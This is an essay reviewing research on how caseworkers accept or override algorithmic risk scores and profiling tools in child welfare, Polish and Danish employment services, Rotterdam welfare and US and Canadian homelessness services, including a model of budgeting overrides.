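Soon after it introduced the tool in 2019, Douglas County let researchers film its teams' conversations, which hospital records and typed notes leave out. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed the transcripts in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Of the 52 recordings, 41 were usable, covering 207 reports. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, including three on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on the initial deliberation.

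Teams spent little time discussing a score that agreed with their decision. When a report they had just closed had a low score, someone would say that it "makes sense" and they would move on. The researchers never saw a team question a score it agreed with, but teams readily found faults in scores they disagreed with, which is close to selective adherence.

Middling scores annoyed people. A team that could not decide on one complicated report turned to the score and got an 8, which was "probably about how we're feeling". Another caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The complaint is reasonable, since the team has to decide whether or not to investigate. But the screen showed the chance of removal at each score, and a team could have agreed to investigate above a certain level, though none of the recorded teams did.

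The team talked about the tool longest when they disagreed with a score. Members then tried to work out why the score was wrong and seldom considered that they might be wrong themselves. They thought the tool gave too much weight to old events, or to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, and that it lacked context. Some of these objections were sound. Caseworkers justified closing four reports by pointing out that the family was already in contact with a social worker or that a parent had already been referred to a drugs counsellor. In another case, they believed the score reflected allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight.

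Other explanations were wrong or unconvincing. Teams often attributed a high score to a parent's criminal record, which the Douglas tool did not use. They could see those records and assumed the tool had them too. One team closed a neglect report with a score of 19 after a caseworker argued that the boy was not malnourished, had soap, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually made it home from school. Nobody can tell from a transcript whether that was a good override, but the argument addressed the allegation and left out the history behind the score.

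A high score changed a decision only twice. In the first case, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. The score was 16, and one caseworker urged the others to look again at the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because another report about the child was already open. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said they did not "feel comfortable", and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open report. Eiermann and colleagues also found no relationship between the scores and the decisions across the recorded reports.

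The figure of two changes in 207 overstates how rare changes were, because only some of the teams had access to a score. The workers also knew that researchers were watching, and the recordings come from the tool's early days, when many staff admitted they did not understand it. One had only skimmed the training material. Later practice may differ because the county has updated the tool and moved its meetings online.

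### The wider trial and a western county

The recordings came from a larger randomised trial in Douglas County, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) report in *Algorithms and Decision-making*. According to Eiermann and colleagues, three of whom also ran that trial, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. They suggest that caseworkers worried more about missing a child in danger than about a needless visit. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became a little shorter.

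The Douglas trial could not show whether the score left children better off. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and the score was randomly assigned to teams each day instead of to households permanently. A family in the control group could therefore get a team that had the score the next time the family was reported. Since most reports concern families with earlier reports, the two groups grew more alike as the trial went on.

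*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), a much larger study, also found small effects. It used about 130,000 records from a large county in the western United States, where a quirk of the case-management system let morning teams, but not afternoon teams, see a score. Teams that could see the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining low-risk families to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. They made no such change for high-risk reports. The effects faded over time, even though teams were consulting the tool more.

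The trial was not randomised, and morning and afternoon teams dealt with somewhat different reports. Because time records were unreliable, the researchers also could not separate morning from afternoon meetings held before the tool arrived, which their method requires. Some of the paper's results conflict. In one analysis, children whose teams used the tool were less likely to be reported again within two years, but another table shows the share reported again rising from 51 to 56 per cent. Vaithianathan led the development of the Douglas tool, so a finding of modest and fading effects at least runs against her interest.

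The display in the western county changed colour with the level of risk, and Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below each change with nearly identical ones just above it. Most of the changes made no difference, but where orange turned to red, at the top of the scale, teams ordered more investigations and more formal ones. This matches the Douglas recordings. Workers elsewhere had also noticed extreme scores and paid little attention to middling ones, but here the display made the difference, since the predicted risk was almost the same on either side of the line.

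Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies might require teams to investigate high-scoring reports unless they give a reason not to. In their county, the score predicted later removals better than the teams' decisions did. But removal is partly the agency's choice, and deciding which families to visit is a different task from predicting which children a court will remove. The hospital data from the Colorado trial are a better guide to whether a compulsory rule would make children safer, and in those data the rule looked likely to add little.

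### Whether the findings fit together

A score can help even if workers almost never change a decision to match it. Suppose, in an invented example, that ten children have a score of 18 and the team can investigate three of their cases. Without the score, it chooses the three whose reports sound worst. With the score, it spends longer on who lives in each home and replaces one of the three with the case of a girl whose mother's violent partner has just moved back in. The team investigates three in ten either way, so a researcher who compared investigation rates at each score would find no effect, even though the team had investigated the case of one more child in danger.

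So the harm results from the larger county are compatible with the recordings from Douglas, though the two measure different things. The Douglas researchers could see whether teams changed their minds because teams had to decide before they saw the score. In the larger county, the score came before the discussion, so there was no decision yet to reverse, and any influence would have been on the discussion itself.

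Still, the recordings offer little direct evidence that a score turns people's attention to new information. In Douglas, people mostly used new information to explain the score away. Only the report about the cuts looks like the process Grimon and Mills describe, in which a team returns to an ambiguous fact after seeing a high score. The timing may explain the difference, since a group that has just agreed on an answer has a reason to defend it. Nobody has tested this by randomly assigning the order and following the children, and a four-week pilot was too short to do so.

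A score can also work in the more ordinary way, by moving decisions towards it, as happened in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised trial there with 4,752 children's referrals, in which supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The trial concerned supervisors' scrutiny of cases, not a team's first decision on whether to visit, which may be one reason its results differed from the other trial's.

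A gain over both the worker alone and the tool alone would be unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, reviewed experiments that combined the two and found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Joint gains were more likely where people were better at the task than the algorithm and knew where they were better. Grimon and Mills argue that their county met this condition because its workers knew that they could see the new allegation and the tool could not. Supervisors there could still explain at the end of the trial that the score only summarised history. The Douglas teams knew that the tool could not use the new report, but they were often wrong about which information it did use.

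The trial in the larger county is therefore decent evidence that a score can help workers, which is mainly what an agency needs to know when choosing whether to give its teams a tool. It is only suggestive evidence that workers improve on the score, which an agency needs to know when considering whether to take the decision away from them.

### Deciding as a team

Team discussion may partly explain why decisions did not simply follow the score. Anyone who wants to follow it has to persuade colleagues who have heard the same report. In Douglas, both changed decisions began when one caseworker voiced a doubt. Eiermann and colleagues think the familiar routine of reaching agreement made people less likely to defer to the score. Haim and Vaithianathan likewise expect less automation bias where a group discusses every report.

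The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies compared teams with individuals. In the larger Colorado county, some of the gaps between groups of children narrowed more when bigger teams used the tool, but team size was not random, and its effect on harm was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Discussion can also reinforce a mistake. Members of the Douglas teams readily gave one another reasons why an unwelcome score must be wrong, and nobody was assigned to argue that it might be right. The county planned for managers to review high-scoring reports that a team wanted to close, but at least one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". A review meant to make teams reconsider can therefore also push them to follow the score.

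## Employment advisers in Poland, Denmark and Rotterdam

Employment advisers in Poland had to supply much of the tool's data themselves, by interviewing the person it was about to classify, whereas the child-protection scores drew mostly on records that other people had made. The advisers could therefore use their discretion both during the interview, through the questions they asked and the answers they ticked, and afterwards, by changing the result on the screen. The software recorded changes to the result, but influence during the interview left almost no trace.

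### Three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres had to place each unemployed person in one of three "profiles of assistance", according to what the government called employment potential. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes the 24-question questionnaire they used. The software filled in eight answers from the office's records on things such as age, sex, education, disability, time out of work and refused job offers. The adviser asked the other 16 questions in an interview and picked each answer from a fixed list. The ministry advised staff to keep the list from clients, because it expected people to lie to get services they were not entitled to.

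Each answer was worth a number of points, which the software added up on two scales, one for distance from the labour market and one for readiness to enter it. It then weighted the totals and compared them with fixed cut-offs. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, written by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas before the scheme closed, gives the share of people assigned to each profile.

| Profile | Supposed potential | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
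|---|---|---|---|
| First | Highest | 2–5% | A limited range, including money to start a business; second-profile services only in exceptional cases |
| Second | Middling | About two thirds | The widest range, with priority over the other groups |
| Third | Lowest | About 30% | No regular programmes; only optional or outsourced ones, which few offices ran |

The third profile had the harshest consequences. One office met some people in it only twice a year, but met some in the second profile every week. There was no procedure for appealing against a profile, though some people complained under general administrative law. Others did not know they had been profiled. One unemployed person told the researchers that the adviser had simply started asking questions, and then asked the researchers what the profiles were. Because clients could do little to object, it was largely up to the adviser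 to catch a wrong result.

The tool did not estimate anyone's chance of finding work, so later events could not prove its results right or wrong, and there is no clear way to judge the quality of advisers' overrides. Ministry officials and job-centre staff agreed the questions and a first version of the points in discussion. A statistician then adjusted the formula to put about 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others. The ministry later changed these targets to 70 and 15 per cent, but the actual shares were quite different. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the data on the unemployed were unreliable and that the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to any analysis. When deciding whether to override a profile, an adviser could only ask whether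 the person needed a service that the profile would close to them.

### Changing the result

Advisers officially made the final decision. They could accept the computer's profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, and a message in green reminded them that the system registered every change.

According to ministry figures from 2015, 49.3 per cent of advisers had changed a profile at least once, but they had changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. Other counts are higher but stay below 4 per cent.

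Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to examine the low rate of corrections. They found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it, so automation bias is probably the wrong explanation for many of these advisers. According to AlgorithmWatch, they were reluctant because they mostly lacked the time to consider a result in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

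The ministry's handbook also allowed advisers to change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a client's attitude and his answers. An adviser who felt that a man was only pretending to want work therefore had official backing for acting on that feeling. The same rule could help a keen client who answered badly, but it came from a ministry that regarded the unemployed as likely cheats. An adviser who overrides a profile on this ground is checking the client's honesty more than the tool.

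### Shaping the answers

Advisers had much more discretion in the interview. One question asked what the person was willing to do to improve their chances of getting a job. The possible answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, taking work below one's qualifications and working without a contract. A client who could not see the list was unlikely to think of them all, so an adviser who read the question aloud and waited would probably tick fewer boxes than one who explained it. An experienced adviser told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she had to explain this question at length and steer the conversation. Others may not have asked every question. An adviser who saw several refused job offers in the file could infer a lack of motivation and tick that answer, even though the offers might have been unsuitable or the person's situation might have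 changed.

Many honest answers were conditional, such as a willingness to work abroad if the pay was good enough, but the form had no place for conditions. In an invented example, a woman is one point over the line for the third profile, and being willing to commute would take two points off her total. She says she would travel for two hours if the wage covered the fare. She can apply for training only if the adviser ticks the box for commuting, which puts her in the second profile. Whether or not the adviser ticks it, the adviser then accepts the computer's result, and the statistics show agreement with the tool.

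Homelessness caused a different problem. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, and neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them, although clients kept mentioning both. Advisers described three ways of coping:

- Some chose the nearest answer. One ticked "too much competition" if the trouble seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills and self-presentation if it seemed to be hygiene.
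- Some looked for another difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health.
- Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

The third profile freed people from the duty to look for work, so an adviser might have meant the last of these kindly. But it also shut someone out of the regular programmes because of a fact the tool was not designed to consider.

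Choices like these can make up for a bad form, but they also hide its faults. If advisers across the country record homelessness as competition, the ministry's data will show a lot of competition and no homelessness, and the ministry won't learn that the list needs an option for homelessness. When advisers override the tool openly, they at least leave a typed reason that someone could read.

Advisers are also harder to hold to account for how they ask questions and record the answers. Discretion in Lipsky's sense operates within legal rules, so a supervisor or a court can compare the decision with the rule. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out that no law specified how an adviser should ask about commuting or handle a conditional answer. The reform's supporters had promised to replace staff's subjective judgement with an objective measurement. In practice, advisers used their judgement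 when recording answers, and clients could not see what they had ticked.

### Four influences on oversight

Sztandar-Sztanderska returned to the Polish tool in *How Context Matters* (2025). She objects that research on oversight has concentrated on the cognitive limits that make people rely too much on automated systems, and has neglected the conditions in which they work. Her framework draws on research into frontline work and on studies of how people use computers. She applies it in a mixed-methods study of the profiling scheme and finds that four groups of factors shape oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The earlier Polish studies include an example of each.

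The ministry presented the tool as advice and left the final decision to staff, but it also wanted uniform decisions from almost 350 local offices that it did not run. An adviser who changed a profile was using an official power but also adding to the variation the ministry wanted to remove. The software logged each change, so the ministry could see who had made it.

Organisation mattered, starting with the workload. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per adviser, and the reform added the interviews without adding staff. That December, the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Many interviews took place in shared offices, where a client might well keep quiet about an illness or a debt. Local management mattered too. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer's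 result effectively settled the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader diagnosis. The law and the software were the same everywhere, so the difference must have come from the offices and the people in them.

Professionalism concerns how advisers understood their own part in the decision. The adviser who reworded the question about job chances treated the interview as a diagnosis she had to get right, whereas one who read out the form and ticked boxes acted more like a data-entry clerk. In the 2022 article, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska had discussed responsibility for decisions and the use of workarounds as individual differences. The newer label, professionalism, matters in practice because an occupation can teach and support a sense of responsibility, while an agency can do little about personality beyond hiring carefully.

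The technology also limited advisers' discretion. An adviser who thought a homeless man belonged in the second profile could move him there, but the questionnaire had no box for the reason. The adviser could record it only in the written justification, which took time and made inspection more likely.

These groups overlap. The green warning was software, but it served a policy of surveillance and had more force in an office whose managers asked about changes. Evidence from one national tool also cannot show how much each factor contributed, since advisers met all of them together. Still, the framework improves on explanations that consider only the adviser's psychology, because training in resisting automation bias would have done little for an adviser who had four minutes and was worried about a supervisor.

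### How the scheme ended

Opposition from outside the job centres ended the scheme. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, went to court for information about the tool and then published the questions and scoring rules. This helped unemployed people understand their results and helped some manipulate them. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The system scored men and women differently, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile.

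The Human Rights Commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018 on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the tool could use, instead of leaving that to the government. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

Its own evaluation had found that 44 per cent of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. The low override rate had hidden this discontent.

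### What Danish caseworkers wanted from a tool

Denmark's labour-market agency introduced a tool that predicts whether someone who has just lost a job is at risk of long-term unemployment. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, asked caseworkers what help they would want from such technology. In autumn 2019, they and the Danish Association of Social Workers held a workshop for about 35 caseworkers from several public services. The researchers then interviewed five job-placement specialists, conducted some telephone interviews and did nine hours of observation.

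The caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction of long-term unemployment, and its value was unclear to them and to the unemployed. They could see a use for a tool that would strengthen their position in discussions with management when a client needed extra resources, and with the client when the caseworker was choosing a job-placement programme.

Agencies rarely mention the first use of scores. A caseworker who already believes that a man needs an expensive course could show a high risk score to a manager who would otherwise refuse to fund it. The score would support her discretion against the budget only when it matched her judgment, though, and a manager could use a low score to turn her down. The second use is more ambiguous for the client, since it gives the caseworker extra authority over someone who may not want the programme. Both findings are about what people expected to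 find useful, and the workshop did not test whether using a tool would help anyone get a course.

Flügge and colleagues also found that software designers tend to misunderstand how caseworkers decide. The official record assigns each decision to one person, but caseworkers depend on notes from colleagues, doctors and unions, and have to agree on what the documents mean. Earlier Danish research they cite found that the information for job placement was spread over more than 20 IT systems and organisations, and described caseworkers in a family department turning to colleagues when they were stuck on a case. A tool built for someone deciding alone could remove some of the conversations in which a colleague might question its recommendation.

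The tools' data comes from the same files, so caseworkers also influence predictions by choosing what to record. Anette Petersen and her co-authors studied this in "We Would Never Write That Down", a paper about how job centres classify the unemployed and the difficulty that creates for AI. The paper is part of Petersen's dissertation, *Discretion and Public Digitalisation* (2021), which is based on three years of fieldwork in two Danish municipalities. She describes discretion as something colleagues negotiate, including when they decide how to gather, present and record information.

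An adviser who leaves something out of a file, unlike one who ticks the nearest box, keeps that information from the tool. The omission can protect a client from a passing suspicion that would otherwise follow her to every later adviser. It can also protect the adviser from having to defend a written remark. But the next colleague to open the file will not have the information. A researcher who has only the database cannot tell why something was left out, or even see that anything is missing.

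### Preparing to meet a client

Danish advisers also receive automatically generated pictures of their clients. In *Automatically Prepared?*, Jørring (2025) used 25 interviews and more than 80 hours of observation to study how advisers make these pictures manageable and meaningful. She identifies three strategies. Automatic preparation simplifies the work. Extended preparation makes it more complex and gives the adviser more to do before the meeting. With in situ preparation, advisers spend as little time as possible beforehand and look things up while they talk to the client.

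Extended preparation uses up the time that the automatic summary should have saved, though it seems the conscientious choice and fits best with the idea that a worker should check the tool against the file. Jørring notes that digital efficiency measures often play a different role from the one their sponsors intended.

In situ preparation can work, even though it can look careless. The adviser looks up a record when the client says something that makes it relevant, and the client is there to explain or contradict it. A Polish adviser who hid the list of answers gave up most of that benefit. However, searching several systems in the middle of a conversation takes skill, and Jørring found that advisers relied on their ability to move quickly through both the software and the bureaucracy. A newcomer might miss an important record without knowing it. Her study describes how advisers cope, but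 does not establish whether any of the three strategies catches more errors than the others.

### Rotterdam's dashboard

Rotterdam's Work and Income department gave its staff a data dashboard. Kersing examined it in her doctoral thesis, *The Digital Welfare State*, defended in March 2026, as part of a wider study of benefit recipients, frontline workers and city government. Dutch municipalities had taken over more of the welfare system in 2015, with orders to run it more cheaply. Supporters of data-driven work expected it to make the municipalities more efficient and to remove the bias in individual judgement.

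New applicants used to start with a meeting, but now they fill in an online form that an adviser reads. In later exchanges, advisers largely collect and check information, fill gaps and correct mistakes in the city's records on the person. They still meet people, but they spend more of their effort on these records. Kersing also argues that data systems now play a leading role in decisions that once rested on the adviser's discretion.

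Relations among staff also changed. Kersing places advisers in what she calls a "frontline-screen-level network", in which the people who meet clients and the people who work with data depend on one another. An adviser in an older office who doubted a colleague's note could ask the client about it at the next appointment, but one who doubts a figure on a dashboard may have met the client less often, and so have less knowledge to check it against, and may need someone else to explain where the figure came from. According to a policy brief from the European research project AUTO-WELF (2025), caseworkers more generally must keep adjusting to new automated systems while the demands of their organisations shift, and automation often moves tasks and responsibilities at the same time.

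Kersing concludes that technology cannot replace human judgement and empathy, but she opens the thesis with testimony that complicates the case for returning to the old kind of adviser. In December 2021, a benefit recipient named Mrs Ceylan told a city committee that municipal employees had entered people's homes and searched everything, even the laundry basket. She also demanded to see all the data the city held on her. She objected to what officials did in person as well as what they might be doing on their computers, and an adviser with more discretion could still have ordered the search.

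### What gave advisers room to disagree

Time is the explanation with the best evidence. The Polish timings come from the ministry's own system and are too short for a careful interview, let alone a written case against the result. Jørring's advisers also had heavy workloads, but some of them saved time on preparation and used it in the meeting, which Polish advisers could not do. An agency that wants advisers to question a tool has to give them time for it.

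The case for training is weaker, because none of these studies compares trained advisers with untrained ones. The content of training also matters. Polish training materials taught staff to watch for dishonest clients, which did little to prepare them to notice when the form itself was misleading. The Danish caseworkers who could not understand the prediction had little basis for trusting or challenging it, though Snow's interviews suggest that a course alone might not have helped them.

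Reformers most often recommend giving staff a say in the design, and Poland did so. Staff from eight job centres helped the ministry write the questionnaire, and 24 centres tested a draft. But the job-centre representatives shared the ministry's belief that most people who would be placed in the third profile had registered only for the free health insurance that came with unemployed status. The representatives wanted to spend less time on this group, and the tool let them. Consultation had produced a questionnaire that suited staff, but the people it classified had no part in writing it. Kersing reports that Dutch municipalities also do not invite benefit recipients to help develop data projects, or actively inform them about the projects.

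Professional identity is the hardest condition to isolate. The Danish caseworkers who took part in a workshop with their own association seem to have assumed they would argue with management on a client's behalf, and they wanted a tool that would help them win. The Polish advisers also disagreed, but mostly in private, through the way they filled in the form. Professional identity alone may not explain this difference, because the Danes were discussing possible tools in a friendly setting, while the Poles had to use an existing one, their changes were logged, and their managers answered for results. A strong professional identity probably makes people more willing to disagree, but it doesn't protect them when a supervisor asks why they did.

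### Whom the advisers protected

Some advisers used their discretion to help clients. The adviser who explained the question about job chances gave people a better opportunity to mention things in their favour. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. The Danish caseworkers' wish for evidence to put before management is a similar example, though it was only a wish.

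There is more Polish evidence of advisers protecting themselves. Advisers who accepted a result they doubted stayed out of the log and did not have to write a justification. Performance targets also encouraged staff to act in their own interest. Offices whose clients found work earned extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. One senior manager told employees to "pick raisins", meaning they should give scarce training places to motivated people in the first profile, who were likely to find jobs anyway. The rules allowed this only as an exception, for clients who needed the help. The manager defended the practice by saying that the office could not help everyone, which was true, and that it brought in bonuses.

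Another adviser welcomed the third profile because "I don't have to take care of them". She said she did not want to waste their time or her own, and that she now had time for people she could help. She did not distinguish between clients who did not want to work and clients who were too ill to work. Her concern about time was reasonable, since each adviser had hundreds of clients and an hour spent on one was an hour taken from another. But the tool had spared her from openly choosing whom to help, and she had no reason to look for mistakes in a result that made her caseload bearable.

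## Overrides as a limited budget in homelessness services

Caseworkers in homelessness services must usually choose whom to help, because a housing place given to one family is unavailable to the next. American services offer several kinds of help, including emergency shelter, which gives people a short-term place to stay, and transitional housing, which is more intensive. Transitional housing generally does more to keep people from needing homelessness services again, but places are scarce.

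Homelessness services usually default to serving the household in greatest need first. Federal policy came to require American services to rank applicants by vulnerability, as Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) explain in *Discretionary Trees*. One common tool, the VI-SPDAT, scored people on their own answers to a questionnaire.

A caseworker may think that a household lower on the list would benefit more, or that a family bound for a shelter should go to transitional housing. She can act on that view only while places remain, and each place she uses leaves fewer for later cases. Managers may also question frequent overrides, as in Allegheny County, but a screener there could close a high-scoring report without using up anything she would need for the next call.

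### When to use an override

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat the caseworker's problem as one of timing. Their imaginary worker has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, two households arrive and there is one place to give. The default gives it to the household that is worse off. The worker can see how much the place would improve each household's welfare. If it would improve the worse-off household's welfare by I₁ and the other's by I₂, the gain from overriding is:

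Δ = I₂ − I₁ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

If the default serves the worse-off household, which would gain 3 units, and the other household would gain 7, an override adds 4. If the gains are reversed, the default is already the better choice and an override adds nothing. In the basic model, a household's gain is unrelated to its need, so the default is the better choice half the time.

The worker must then decide whether to override now or keep the override for later. Let V(τ, k) be the total welfare she can expect with τ periods left and k overrides in hand. With τ periods left, including the current one, she should override if:

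Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1).

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is the loss the worker expects later from having one fewer override. It falls as the periods run out, and it is lower when she has more overrides left. Free capacity has the same effect as a larger budget. When people move out of transitional housing, the threshold drops and the worker can override for smaller gains, even though the default is wrong just as often as before.

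Under the paper's main theorem, the worker's override rate depends on how the gains from overriding are distributed, not on their overall size. If every gain doubles, the threshold doubles too, and the override rate stays the same. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous, such as a place that gets someone away from imminent violence, she should save her overrides for those few. If gains are fairly similar, she should use overrides more evenly, because waiting is unlikely to bring a much better case.

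The model fits housing only loosely in one respect. The worker in the model has a place to give in every period, and an override only changes who gets it. A caseworker who overrides the default to move a family from a shelter to transitional housing, however, uses a place that the default would have left free.

### An example with one override left

This illustration is not from the paper. A worker has one override left, and the gain from using it in any period is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. V(n) is the value of still holding the override with n periods to come. With one period to come, she will use it whatever the gain, so V(1) is the average gain, 0.5.

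With more periods to come, she uses the override in the next one only if the gain exceeds V(n − 1), the value of continuing to wait. Call that value v. The gain exceeds v with probability 1 − v and then averages (1 + v)/2. Otherwise she keeps an override worth v. Adding the two possibilities gives (1 − v)(1 + v)/2 + v², which simplifies to:

V(n) = (1 + V(n − 1)²)/2.

So V(2) = (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. Over three periods, the worker should behave as follows.

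| Periods to come | Threshold | Chance of overriding if she still can | Chance of overriding in this period, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.625 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| One | 0.5 | 50% | 31.25% |
| None | 0 | 100% | 31.25% |

She would pass up a gain of 0.55 in the first period but take it in the second. Yet she is slightly more likely to use the override in the first period than in either later period, because she may have already used it before the later periods arrive. A falling threshold therefore does not always lead to late use.

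A second override would lower the first threshold. She could expect a total gain of 1 from the last two periods if she still had two overrides, and 0.625 if she had only one. Using one immediately would therefore reduce her expected later gain by 0.375, and any larger immediate gain would justify it.

### What caseworkers did in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with 2008 to 2014 records from St. Louis, Missouri. Caseworkers there had no decision tool or formula for setting priorities, so the researchers reconstructed a default from the workers' own decisions. They used decision trees from the 2023 paper, which predict a household's placement from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions. The trees could use 34 facts about a household, including age, income and calls to the homelessness hotline. One tree predicted transitional housing for households headed by a woman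 under 19.

In this study, an "override" is a placement that differs from the prediction. By that measure, caseworkers overrode the default in 21.3 per cent of cases. In an upgrade, the household got transitional housing when the tree had predicted a shelter. The researchers call the reverse "rationing" because it saves a transitional place.

Some of these overrides may have been ordinary practice that the tree failed to predict. There is no record of the caseworkers' routine to check the tree against. A more complex model predicted placements much better, so caseworkers evidently followed patterns that four questions cannot capture. However, 18.8 per cent of placements still counted as overrides when the researchers used the complex model as the default, and the main results changed little with shorter or longer trees.

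The researchers calculated the daily share of overrides and related it to the number of people who had left each service in the previous week. The table shows how the odds changed when departures rose by one standard deviation. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

| More departures in the previous week | Odds of an upgrade | Odds of rationing |
|---|---|---|
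| From emergency shelter (5.7 more) | 16% lower | 16% higher |
| From transitional housing (4.4 more) | 10% higher, though possibly by chance (p = 0.078) | 19% lower |

Caseworkers moved households towards whichever service had places, but their overall override rate did not detectably change. An agency that tracked only the overall rate would have missed this shift. The result is consistent with a threshold for overriding that falls when places open, but also with any simpler account in which workers respond to scarcity, so Pokharel and colleagues treat it as a check on the model's consistency with the data.

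The overall override rate varied with the calendar. The odds of an override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, and 24 per cent lower at weekends. They were also higher in October, when the federal fiscal year starts, than in most later months. Compared with October, they were 30 per cent lower in November, 41 per cent lower in December and 29 per cent lower in June.

### Whether the model explains the timing

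In the February 2026 version of their paper, Pokharel and colleagues said that the capacity and timing patterns validated the model's central mechanism. They were more cautious in a revised version, where they noted that high rates early in a cycle resemble what the theory predicts when gains are fairly similar, but presented the calendar results only as a description.

The caution is justified, because workers in the full model show very little tendency to use overrides early. In the paper's simulation with 20 periods and five overrides, a worker who faces fairly similar gains overrides at a nearly constant rate, while a worker who faces a few enormous gains waits until near the end. Only one of the two-period examples favours the first period, and its possible gains are almost identical. The figures in that example imply a 34.5 per cent chance of overriding in the first period and about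 32.8 per cent in the second, a much smaller difference than that between Mondays and other weekdays.

Override rates also did not decline steadily from an early peak over either the week or the fiscal year. Tuesday and Friday rates were close enough to Monday's that the differences could be due to chance, while Wednesday and Thursday rates were clearly lower. The sharpest fall of the fiscal year came in November and December, its second and third months. By February the rate was almost back to October's level, and in September, the last month, it was not reliably different from October's. A worker using up a yearly budget would not produce that pattern.

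Most of the variation in overrides came from rationing, and the differences for upgrades were smaller and less certain. In the model's terms, caseworkers were saving more transitional places on Mondays and in October, when the theory predicts they would spend more.

Staffing and intake may be a more ordinary explanation. Fewer people work at weekends, so difficult decisions may wait until Monday, and households that have waited may be in a worse state. Extra cases alone would not raise the share of overrides, but a different mix of cases could. The researchers also tested whether the number of places left mattered more as the fiscal year went on and found no evidence that it did. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether workers were budgeting overrides or whether these other explanations account for the pattern. The records also show no sign of an actual allowance of overrides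 renewed each Monday or October.

### Which households caseworkers upgraded

The 2023 paper has better evidence about the caseworkers' judgement. Pokharel and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much transitional housing, compared with a shelter, would reduce each household's chance of returning to homelessness services. The caseworkers had never seen these estimates. Households that they placed in transitional housing when the tree had predicted a shelter stood to benefit more than randomly chosen households with the same prediction. Households that they placed in a shelter when the tree had predicted transitional housing did not stand to lose significantly more than comparable households.

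This suggests that the overrides were good, at least the upgrades, but the evidence comes from predictions based on the records, not from an experiment. The estimates also leave out anything a caseworker learned in conversation but did not record.

Caseworkers mostly made exceptions, in both directions, for households that the researchers' measure rated as less vulnerable. Whether such an upgrade is an improvement depends on the service's purpose. Under the 2026 model, giving a place to someone who will benefit more is a gain, even if another household is in greater need. An agency committed to helping the neediest first could see the same decision as a failure to follow its policy.

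### What shelter staff in Calgary would hand over

Caseworkers also need time to find out whether a case deserves an exception. The model leaves out this time because it assumes the worker sees the gain from an exception immediately. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025) clearly shows the need for this time. It reports a field study at the Calgary Drop-In Centre, a Canadian emergency shelter that serves nearly 7,000 people a year. From 2022 to 2024, the researchers worked with 16 of the shelter's staff to design a tool for looking through clients' records.

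The tool was for a committee that reviews serious bans from the building. A ban can last for months and leave someone outside in dangerous cold. The committee can lift it, shorten it or replace it with a condition, such as talking to a supervisor. Its weekly list usually has 20 to 40 people, so a two-hour meeting allows three to six minutes per person. Some meetings run longer.

Staff largely rejected counts of past bans and keyword summaries and asked to read the original notes, though the researchers had expected such busy people to want summaries. The finished tool put the notes, bans, visits and housing status on one page and made no recommendation. All seven staff interviewed at the end liked it, and several said it saved time.

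Staff had specific reasons for not letting the data decide. One ban was recorded as "Harm to Staff", but according to the note the client had only attempted it. Workers recorded trouble more often than good behaviour. In one stabbing, a woman had handed a man the knife, and the records could not show whether refusing to use it would have put him in danger. Data could still support a client's case. One committee member said that a chart of past bans made a severe ban on someone with a clean record look suspicious. Before the chart, the committee member would have assumed that the ban was right.

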